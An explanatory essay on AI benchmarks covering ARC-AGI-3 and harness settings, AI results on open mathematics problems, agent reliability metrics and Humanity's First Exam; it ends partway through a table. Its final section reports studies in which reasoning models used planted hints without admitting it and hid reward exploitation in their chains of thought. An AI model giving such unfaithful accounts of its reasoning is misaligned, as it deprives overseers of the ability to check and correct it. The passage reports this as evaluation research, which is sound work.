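The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to find such failures. It consists of 135 small handmade games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to discover them by trying things out. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern in the corner. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier.

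The foundation took several precautions against shortcuts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. The developers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. They published only 25 of the games and made the other 110 harder and different in kind. Companies' models play 55 of those 110 through the companies' own servers, and the other 55 are for an annual contest.

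Finishing a level isn't enough for full marks. The score depends on how many actions the player needed compared with people:

level score = (h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline, which is the median among people who completed the level. The score is capped slightly above the human level so that one lucky exploit can't dominate. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4% and is then stopped. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

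This rule makes low scores hard to interpret. A model that finished the first level of every five-level game in as many actions as a human and then got stuck would score 6.7%. If it needed 3.7 times as many actions to finish those levels, it would score 0.5%.

That was the best score at launch. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. The foundation compared these scores with its finding that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it meant that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%, which is well short of 100% but still far above the models' scores.

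### How a harness changed the result

The harness for the official scores was deliberately minimal. It provided no tools, only a short prompt with the instruction to win. Each model's visible reply carried over to its next turn, so the reply could include notes for later use.

The foundation had tried richer harnesses and decided against them. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness from Duke University and 97.1% with it. The harness let the model run code to search its own history. In another game, the model scored 0.0% either way. The foundation concluded that scores achieved with such harnesses measure their builders' ingenuity, and that a future AGI wouldn't need "task-specific external handholding".

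ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* then examined why models failed, using 160 replays and reasoning records from two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 identified by its fourth action that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another released paint, but it never combined these into a plan. Models also mistook the games for Tetris or Breakout, and sometimes finished a level without learning its rules. In one game, Opus 4.7 wrongly inferred that clicking teleported its character. Acting on this happened to work on the first level, but the model failed the second. ARC Prize treated all of these as weaknesses of the models.

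OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offered a different explanation at the end of July. The company's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, although it had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics and could finish a Pokémon game. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

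OpenAI changed two settings to match its own products. The model kept its private reasoning, and the software summarized the record when it grew too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an interest in this result. The Decoder's comparison of OpenAI's 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was a poor one, because OpenAI's figure came from the easier public games. The comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with itself is much more convincing, because the model and the games were the same. Chollet accepted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue" but thought this was fine if testers report the settings and the cost.

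OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 2. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on 55 unpublished games in two harnesses. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
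| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly affects the score with the Provider Adapter but matters much more in the standard harness, though there the model scores twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain this exception. Perhaps a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

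Neither added feature contains a hint about the games, so the objection to handholding doesn't apply to the 99.9%. ARC Prize now reports both figures, because it thinks an AGI should be able to pass with only its own notes and because the standard harness tests every company's model the same way. Whether a model can pass with only its notes is worth knowing, but it is a strange condition for general intelligence. A person who forgot their reasoning after each move and had only their notes would probably do much worse too.

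The models also improved. Within the minimal set-up, the best score rose from 0.5% in March to 30.2% in July and 62.7% in September. The harness hid part of what the models could do, and it's impossible to tell without running the same models again how much of ARC Prize's earlier diagnosis was about the harness.

### Why its makers don't call this general intelligence

In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline excludes everyone who failed the level, so beating it is harder than beating the typical person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but it now says Astra has passed human parity on this measure.

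It nevertheless doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Its reasons are that the games have a tightly bounded format, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal. Real situations often have none of these features. It also says it made clear at launch that a perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI.

Some evidence supports the suspicion that the standard for general intelligence is raised as models approach it. The foundation said that its official leaderboard was meant to help the public sense how close models are to "human-level general intelligence", and six months later the best model scored 99.9%. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the gap between AI and AGI "definitionally a moving target".

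But the foundation's position is consistent with its definition, under which an AGI can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Because the definition covers any skill, failing to learn even one easy skill in a fair test counts against a system, while learning 55 new games confirms only a small part of the claim. The rest needs an argument that the games are representative of the skills humans can acquire. Nobody has given one, and one studio made all of these games to one set of rules.

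"As efficiently" is also disputable, because the score counts only actions. The 99.9% run cost $18,817. If that paid for one pass through the 55 games, the cost was about $342 a game, compared with about $13 for a human tester before bonuses. Astra was therefore far less cost-efficient than a human, though this is a weak long-term objection because AI prices fall quickly.

Training towards the test is a more serious worry. The foundation released sample games in July 2025, more than a year before Astra, and warned that a company could train on large numbers of similar games. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra doesn't discuss whether OpenAI did this. The test games are secret and varied, which makes a perfect score from such training less likely but not impossible.

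Other companies caught up within weeks, and the benchmark can no longer separate the leading models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with the provider adapter.

Some models score high on ARC-AGI-2 but very low on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% and 5.81%. If both tests measure the ability to learn something new, the first result suggests that these models have a lot of it and the second suggests that they have almost none. Perhaps ARC-AGI-3 requires exploration and planning that ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles don't, or perhaps developers have trained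 much harder on the grid puzzles. The results page doesn't list which harness produced each score, so the low ARC-AGI-3 scores may also understate what these models can do, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

The annual contest gives some support to that suspicion. Entrants run openly available models offline on limited hardware, and Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard using a compressed open model and one graphics card. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions, then record in files which rules they have confirmed or ruled out. The result came from many design and training choices rather than any single component. So an open model can do well at these games if someone supplies a good method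 of investigation. The foundation banned such systems from its official leaderboard because their scores may reflect the designer's intelligence rather than the model's.

### Did the scores overstate anything?

Much of the case against benchmarks assumes that scores flatter the models. In mathematics, the best evidence now points the other way.

In 2021, AI systems struggled with math word problems for schoolchildren. They later did well on GSM8K and its harder successors, and in mid-2025 models from two companies reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduces a benchmark of unsolved problems, treats these gains as significant and says AI will probably soon solve problems no human has solved, even though a skeptic could say that the earlier problems all had known answers and resembled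 published ones.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines 722 papers on 372 open problems that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026. The papers solve about 63% of the problems in full and another 27% in special cases. One proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. No one had previously excluded a strip of any fixed width. Another proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis itself on November 20.

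djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 had fallen in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a whole year was four. The count includes problems that humans solved with heavy help from AI, and frequency of mention is only a rough guide to importance, but no plausible correction would make a jump of that size disappear.

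The usual objections to scores don't apply to these results, because an open problem has no known solution to leak or to train a model on. Only a minority of the results were counterexamples, which brute-force search might find. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's release the share was 21%. Most of the results in that release were also cheap. Leech and colleagues put the average at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly $100 to $1,000 a result.

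There is also some evidence of flexible thinking. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer reports finding a favorite trick of his, and two papers that use it, in the models' solutions to two problems that he says could not be farther apart. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. Applying an idea from one area in another is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence, at least within mathematics. Leech and colleagues are less impressed by the originality of the zeta proof, whose stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible, but much excellent human mathematics fits that description.

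Anyone who said in 2025 that high scores in mathematics were an illusion was wrong. If anything, the scores understated the models' ability, because a test on which models approach 100% can't measure whether they could solve harder problems.

The inference from mathematical ability to general intelligence is much weaker. OpenAI's model solved 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted, or 9%. That is astonishing for problems of this kind, but we can infer little from it about the other 91%. In an interview with Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt expected AI's abilities to remain uneven for a long time even within mathematics, and the year's events don't refute this. Mathematics is also the ideal case under the foundation's theory that reasoning models succeed where they have knowledge and exact feedback. Computers can check proofs, and 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete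 proof in the proof-checking language Lean. Office work has no such checker, and none of the six models in Epoch AI's workplace trial met its standard for an employee.

However, the autumn's proofs weaken the foundation's theory somewhat. The spring 2026 paper that proposed the theory described machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" as well outside our reach. People can disagree about whether the proofs amount to such innovation, but they come much closer to it than the paper led readers to expect.

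### What each side would accept

The people who disagree about general intelligence aren't all waiting for the same evidence.

Hendrycks and colleagues would call a system generally intelligent only if it matched an educated adult on all ten abilities. Proving more theorems would not bring GPT-5 closer to that standard, because it already had full marks in mathematics. It would get much closer if it could learn a procedure and still follow it a month later. Anyone who cites a common factor in benchmark scores as evidence of general intelligence needs to show that the factor remains after accounting for model size and shared training, and that it predicts performance on kinds of task not used to find it.

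The ARC Prize Foundation's standard is that no gap should remain between what people can readily learn and what machines can. It is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself. Under this standard, however, failing to find a gap might only mean that nobody has looked in the right place. It would be fairer to say in advance how wide a search would be enough.

Those who think current systems are already general can point to GPT-6 Astra learning unfamiliar games and to proofs across most broad areas of mathematics. They should also say what evidence would change their minds. One good example would be a large set of tasks that ordinary people learn quickly but models keep failing, even when the models keep their memory and run with their developers' recommended settings. Before July 2026, ARC-AGI-3 seemed to be such a set.

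The most informative new test would probably cover many kinds of activity in several formats, using tasks that people with no connection to AI companies wrote after the model was finished. The testers would run each model in both a common harness and the one its developer recommends, give human volunteers the same tasks, and publish the costs. Skeptics and believers could then make competing predictions about the same test.

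## Whether accurate systems are reliable

Even if a benchmark is sound and measures the ability it names, accuracy is weak evidence for claim 3, that the system exercises this ability every time. The two models that scored 97% differed in this respect, and the difference is much greater at a score of 60%.

Two agents can both score 60% on a benchmark in different ways. A steady agent always solves the same 60% of the tasks and fails the rest. An erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving any task each time it tries.

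Repeating the tasks reveals the difference. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If an agent has a chance p of solving a task on each independent attempt, then for that task:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The tester calculates each figure for each task, then averages across tasks. Outcome consistency, a related measure, is the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The squared term is 1 for a task that the agent always solves or always fails, and 0 for a task that it solves half the time.

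| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| pass@5 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| pass^5 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that pass@k shows whether an agent can complete a task when given retries, while pass^k shows whether its success is reproducible.

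Rabanser and colleagues consider an agent like the steady one far more manageable, which is true if somebody knows which 60% of tasks it can do. But the erratic agent is better wherever right answers are easy to recognize. A programmer with good automatic tests could let it try up to five times and get working code 99% of the time. An airline can't retry refunds this way, because the first attempt has already moved the money.

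Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested an agent built on GPT-5 on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks. In ten attempts at each task, the agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. Its results were therefore consistent on about 58% of the tasks, including the 22% it never solved, and varied between attempts on the other 42%.

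When the researchers removed random word choice from three smaller models, two became more reliable and one became less so, and all three still solved many tasks on some runs but not others. Clearer instructions helped more. When the team rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, the share that the GPT-5 agent solved on all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Some apparent unreliability therefore comes from agents interpreting a vague request differently each time. However, the team took the missing details from the grading software, and real users may not know in advance which details matter.

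### Four dimensions of reliability

Reliability means more than repeated success. Engineers traditionally define it as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition can't yet be applied to AI agents, because nobody has fixed the range of tasks agents will perform or agreed on what counts as a failure. They instead measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, which are recurring concerns in aviation, nuclear power, car safety and similar fields. They use twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1.

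Consistency is the average of three scores. The first is outcome consistency. The second compares the kinds of actions the agent takes, and their order, from run to run. The third is lower when cost, time and the number of calls to outside software vary more.

Robustness compares accuracy under changed conditions with ordinary accuracy:

robustness = min(accuracy under changed conditions / ordinary accuracy, 1)

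An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The researchers calculate this score for faults in the agent's tools, changes in data formats and reworded instructions, then average the three.

Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence indicates when it has failed. After each task, the researchers ask the agent how confident it is, from 0 to 100. To measure calibration, they group tasks by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't separate successes from failures. A company that wants to pass doubtful cases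 to a human needs discrimination to identify them.

The overall predictability score is meant to combine calibration and discrimination. It uses the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts:

predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence as a fraction, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

The researchers define safety narrowly. They multiply the share of tasks on which the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a grave one as 1. They leave safety out of their overall index, which averages the other three dimensions equally, because they don't want good averages to hide rare disasters. But the safety score can hide them too. An agent that commits one grave violation in 100 tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits four minor violations.

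### What the Princeton experiment found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They closed the leaks in GAIA and used its 165 tasks, along with the 26 tau-bench airline tasks without known faults. Each agent attempted every task five times, with the randomness of its word choice set to zero where the developer allowed it. The team then repeated the tasks under changed conditions, including instructions that GPT-4o had rewritten in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations.

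Agents often failed tasks that they had solved on another run. Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 in Princeton's public tracker. The agents repeated the kinds of action they took more consistently (0.77 to 0.90) than the order of those actions (0.58 to 0.78). Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

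Consistency isn't always good, though. The least accurate agent solved only 16.7% of tasks, but it had the fifth-highest outcome consistency (0.80) because it failed so regularly.

The current consistency figures come from a corrected formula. The original formula gave a task 0 unless all five results were the same, so four successes out of five earned no more credit than three. Four outside readers noticed the mistake. Under the corrected formula, four successes out of five score (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

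The corrected scores are still slightly too high as estimates of long-run consistency, because five runs can agree by luck. On average, K independent runs raise the score from its true value C to C + (1 − C)/K. The erratic agent would therefore score about 0.23 after five runs, although its true consistency is 0.04. Removing this effect lowers the tracker's range from 0.55–0.87 to roughly 0.44–0.84. This isn't another mistake, because Princeton chose the formula to describe the runs it observed, but a buyer cares more about future runs.

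Most agents coped well with faulty tools and changed data formats, while scores for reworded instructions ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures better than rephrasing. But their fault test was mild. The software interfered with 20% of tool calls, but according to the published pseudocode it then retried each one up to three times, with chances of 30%, 50% and 70% of letting it through. An agent would have seen an error on only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021). The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence of how agents would handle frequent tool failures at a real airline.

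Calibration was better in recent models, but discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, was poor. Discrimination scores in the tracker range from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent, which solved 80.0% of tasks, is tied for the lowest. On tau-bench, most agents' discrimination was no better than chance. Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on tau-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

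### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

The Princeton study's main conclusion is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy produced only small gains in reliability. Yet accuracy correlates strongly with the reliability index (0.92) across the 15 agents in the tracker.

Both can be true because a correlation measures how closely points follow a line, not how steep the line is. The line of best fit rises by only 0.026 for every 10 points of accuracy. The least accurate agent has an accuracy of 16.7% and an index of 0.69, while the most accurate has an accuracy of 80.0% and an index of 0.85. Someone could use accuracy to guess which of two of these agents has the higher index, but a much more accurate agent would not be much more reliable.

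The apparent size of the lag depends on the scales. A point of accuracy and a hundredth of the index aren't the same unit, and robustness, which makes up a third of the index, already averages 0.93 and has little room to rise. It may be fairer to compare how much of each shortfall disappeared. Between those two agents, the failure rate fell by about three quarters and the index's distance from a perfect score fell by about half, so the index still lags, though less dramatically.

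The strong correlation between accuracy and the index comes mostly from predictability. An extra 10 points of accuracy goes with a rise of 0.059 in predictability, 0.012 in consistency and 0.007 in robustness. Since the index weights each dimension equally, predictability accounts for about three quarters of its slope. The correlation between accuracy and the average of the other two dimensions is only about 0.55.

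Rabanser and colleagues describe their dimensions as independent of raw capability, but the Brier score has accuracy built into it. Suppose an agent with accuracy a reports the same confidence c on every task. Its predictability is:

1 − (c − a)² − a(1 − a) = 1 − c² + (2c − 1)a

If the agent always claims to be certain, c is 1 and the formula reduces to a, so its predictability equals its accuracy. If it always reports 80% confidence, its predictability rises by 0.06 for every 10 points of accuracy, which is almost exactly the slope across the 15 agents. At the agents' average accuracy of 55%, this gives a predictability of 0.69, close to their actual average of 0.70.

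The agents' discrimination is better than chance, so they don't report 80% every time. But their predictability rises with accuracy no faster than it would if they did, so this trend is no evidence that more accurate agents are better at identifying their likely failures. Calibration can also improve without any gain in this ability, because an overconfident agent becomes better calibrated if its accuracy rises towards its confidence, even if its confidence stays the same. Discrimination is better evidence of the ability, because an agent that always reports the same confidence scores 0.5 whatever its accuracy. Discrimination has improved less than calibration.

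The index therefore overstates the evidence that accuracy brings reliability. Without the predictability term, the correlation is weaker and the slope is even shallower, at about 0.009 for every 10 points of accuracy.

Some newer evidence, however, suggests that stronger models are more reliable. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, at diagnosing the root causes of faults. Each model attempted every case three times. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, depending on the set-up. The share solved on some attempts but not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol, so the share solved all three times must have risen by at least 26 points. The paper concludes that the main benefit of a stronger model is reliability.

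This result suggests that reliability doesn't always lag behind accuracy, but it doesn't refute the Princeton finding, because it covers one kind of task and doesn't count variation in cost, actions or wording. The newest model in the Princeton study dates from May 2026, so the study can't show whether reliability still lags in the models that lead the rankings in late 2026.

In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they could be wrong. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. That is a reasonable guess, but they can't test it with their data.

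### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, the Google DeepMind benchmark with the question about coffee mugs, provides evidence about newer models without the complications of tools and long tasks. Its questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill.

The scoring starts from the six attempts at each question. If c of the six are correct, the benchmark estimates the chance that four attempts would all succeed by counting the possible groups of four:

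pass^4 = C(c, 4)/C(6, 4)

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from the c correct ones, and C(6, 4) is 15. A question with six correct attempts scores 1. With five it scores 5/15, or a third, with four it scores 1/15, and with three or fewer it scores 0. The family score, which Kelly and colleagues call family pass^4, is the product of the four questions' scores. It estimates the chance of getting all sixteen answers right if each question is asked four times. A single wrong answer among a family's 24 attempts cuts its score from 1 to a third.

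| Model | Single-attempt accuracy | At least one of four right | All four right | Whole family right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best models averaged 85.8% on whole families. Much of the drop from their single-attempt scores comes from requiring sixteen right answers in a row instead of one. If their errors had been spread randomly across all attempts, they would have averaged only about 60%. They did better because their errors cluster on particular questions.

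Clustering is most obvious in GPT-6.2 Astra. Its chance of at least one right answer in four is only 0.4 points higher than its chance of four right answers. Like the steady agent, when it fails a question, it nearly always fails it every time. GPT-6 Luna is much more erratic, with a difference of 24.5 points. Averaged over the 18 models in the main comparison, about half of the shortfall on whole families comes from questions a model never got right and half from questions it sometimes got right.

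Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail for lack of ability, because they can solve nearly every family of questions at least once. But a model counts as able to solve a family if at least one of sixteen attempts succeeds. It can get a perfect mark on this measure by answering just one of a family's four questions correctly in three of six attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% on it but almost always gets about a dozen questions wrong. Inability seems to explain those failures better than inconsistency does.

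Among the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one question, and the model got the other three right on all six attempts. This is strange if each family tests one skill. Models from different companies also tended to fail the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, while the other three accounted for 11 in total. Either that question is hard for current models or something is wrong with it. The team had checked the family by hand, and when it asked Claude Fable 5.2 to review the failures, the model classified only 3% of wrong answers as possibly defensible.

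On this exam, a model's accuracy rank almost perfectly predicts its reliability rank. Ordering the 18 models by single-attempt accuracy gives the same order as the family scores, except that two pairs of neighbors swap places. The family score better shows how far apart the models are. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts and by 29.4 points on whole families.

### Where the easy questions go wrong

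Claude Fable 5.2 classified about 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception, and a second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, classified 72% that way. The largest groups were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%). In more than half of the counting errors, the answer was off by one or had one element wrong. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, were a recurring problem.

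The models made these errors by misreading images they had been given, unlike the errors that appear when testers remove the images. More reasoning didn't help much. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its family score on mathematical and symbolic tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on vision tasks only from 66.8% to 69.9%. The café owner who wants to spot cold coffees by camera therefore can't expect longer reasoning to fix a miscount.

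The exam's error rates, however, are probably higher than ordinary users would see, because the team kept a question only if at least one of a panel of existing models failed it at least once. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team had finished writing the questions, so the selection is less unfair to them, but the questions are still not typical of everyday use.

The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Four people answered the original question in each family, using only pen and paper. They were right 90.8% of the time, below the single-attempt accuracy of the twelve best models. Even that figure overstates people's accuracy, because the team had dropped every family whose original question fewer than three of the four could solve. Nobody asked people to answer all four versions four times, and some of them would surely have made mistakes.

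People and models find different things hard. On the full set of candidate questions, people did best on vision, where the models did worst. A person who checks a model's work may therefore catch many of its mistakes, as long as they look at the picture as well as the answer.

### How many successes are enough?

Suppose the café owner tests the system on some cups and it makes no mistakes. This can't show that the failure rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate could plausibly be. If the system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

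(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the system judges 300 cups without a mistake, the owner can be fairly confident that it fails on less than 1% of cups. One failure in the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

The rule shows how little a handful of repeats can establish. An agent that succeeds on all five attempts at a task might still fail at it as much as 45% of the time. (The exact equation gives this figure, since 3/n is too rough for so few trials.)

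It also requires independent trials from the conditions that matter. Three hundred photographs of the same cup in good light are not 300 trials of the café. Milletarì and Kundu express the difference between more tasks and more attempts in a formula, which in simpler notation is:

variance of the average score = (B + W/N)/M

M is the number of tasks and N is the number of attempts at each. B is the variance in the true success rate between tasks, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same task. For the steady agent, B is 0.24 and W is 0. For the erratic agent, B is 0 and W is 0.24. With 26 tasks and five attempts at each, the standard error is 9.6 points for the steady agent's score and 4.3 points for the erratic agent's. Extra attempts at the same tasks would make the erratic agent's score more precise, but not the steady agent's. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts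 also can't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks.

This limits what even perfect results on existing benchmarks could prove. An agent that never failed any of the 26 sound tau-bench tasks could still fail on up to about 11% of similar tasks. A model that never failed on Humanity's First Exam could still fail on up to about 2% of similar families.

### Would near-perfect accuracy settle the matter?

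A system that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully claim to be certain every time. One could therefore argue that reliability is a problem only because accuracy is still too low. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder ones.

Accuracy can guarantee a good deal of consistency without being perfect, so the objection is stronger than that reply suggests. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance of five successes in a row, averaged over tasks, is at least 99.5%. Outcome consistency is at least 0.996, and an agent that always claimed to be certain would have a predictability of 0.999. A buyer who could count on 99.9% accuracy would have little reason to study those metrics separately.

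An accuracy of 99.9% doesn't show that a system is robust, because the figure holds only for the conditions under which it was measured. A system could reach it on tidy instructions and do much worse on typos and half-finished sentences. Accuracy also doesn't show how bad the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of two agents that manage files equally accurately. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, and the other occasionally deletes documents from a shared drive. Raising both agents' accuracy to 99.9% would make the deletions rarer, but an office that ran 10,000 tasks a day would still have about ten failures a day, and ten deletions would be much more serious than ten misplaced files.

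In *New Paper*, the Princeton researchers suggest that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999% for reliability to stop being an issue, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. They don't derive these figures from any particular use, so it is hard to know whether the thresholds are too strict or too lenient. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the lower threshold would take about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and the higher one would take about 300,000.

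## Whether a correct answer comes with a trustworthy explanation

A system could pass all 300,000 of those trials and still give a false reason for every answer. For example, an oracle might always say correctly whether a mole in a photograph is cancerous, then invent an explanation about the mole's border and color, even though neither feature affected the diagnosis. That explanation would be useless to a dermatologist who wants to know how the oracle tells cancerous moles from harmless ones.

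Claim 4 is that people can check a system's reasons for its answers, and no accuracy benchmark scores this.

### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

People use several words for what makes a system understandable, and the words don't mean the same thing:

- Explainability is the degree to which people can learn why a system gave an answer, well enough to check it.
- Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand the system's internal workings.
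- Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to the person who reads it.
- Faithfulness is whether a stated explanation reflects what in fact produced the answer.

A short list of rules for granting loans is interpretable even if nobody writes an explanation of it. The oracle's paragraphs are plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation can also reveal a bad reason. If a bank's system refused a loan because of the applicant's first name, and its explanation shows this, the applicant at least has grounds for complaint.

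Language models, which have trained on enormous amounts of human explanation, easily produce plausible explanations. Readers can judge only plausibility from the explanation itself, as the models showed when they convincingly described missing images.

### Planting a hint

To test faithfulness, researchers need an answer whose cause they already know. The usual way to get one is to plant a hint:

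1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to C, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the model's reasoning admits using the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answer changes caused by hints in which the model's written reasoning mentions using the hint. If hints change 40 answers and the reasoning mentions using the hint in 10 of those cases, the rate is 25%.

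*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues, measured how often a model that used a hint mentioned it in its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint 39% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so somewhat less often. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

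Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 openly available models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint that always pointed to a wrong answer. The five text-based kinds changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate depended heavily on the hint and also varied by model, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

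| What the hint says about the wrong answer | Switches | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
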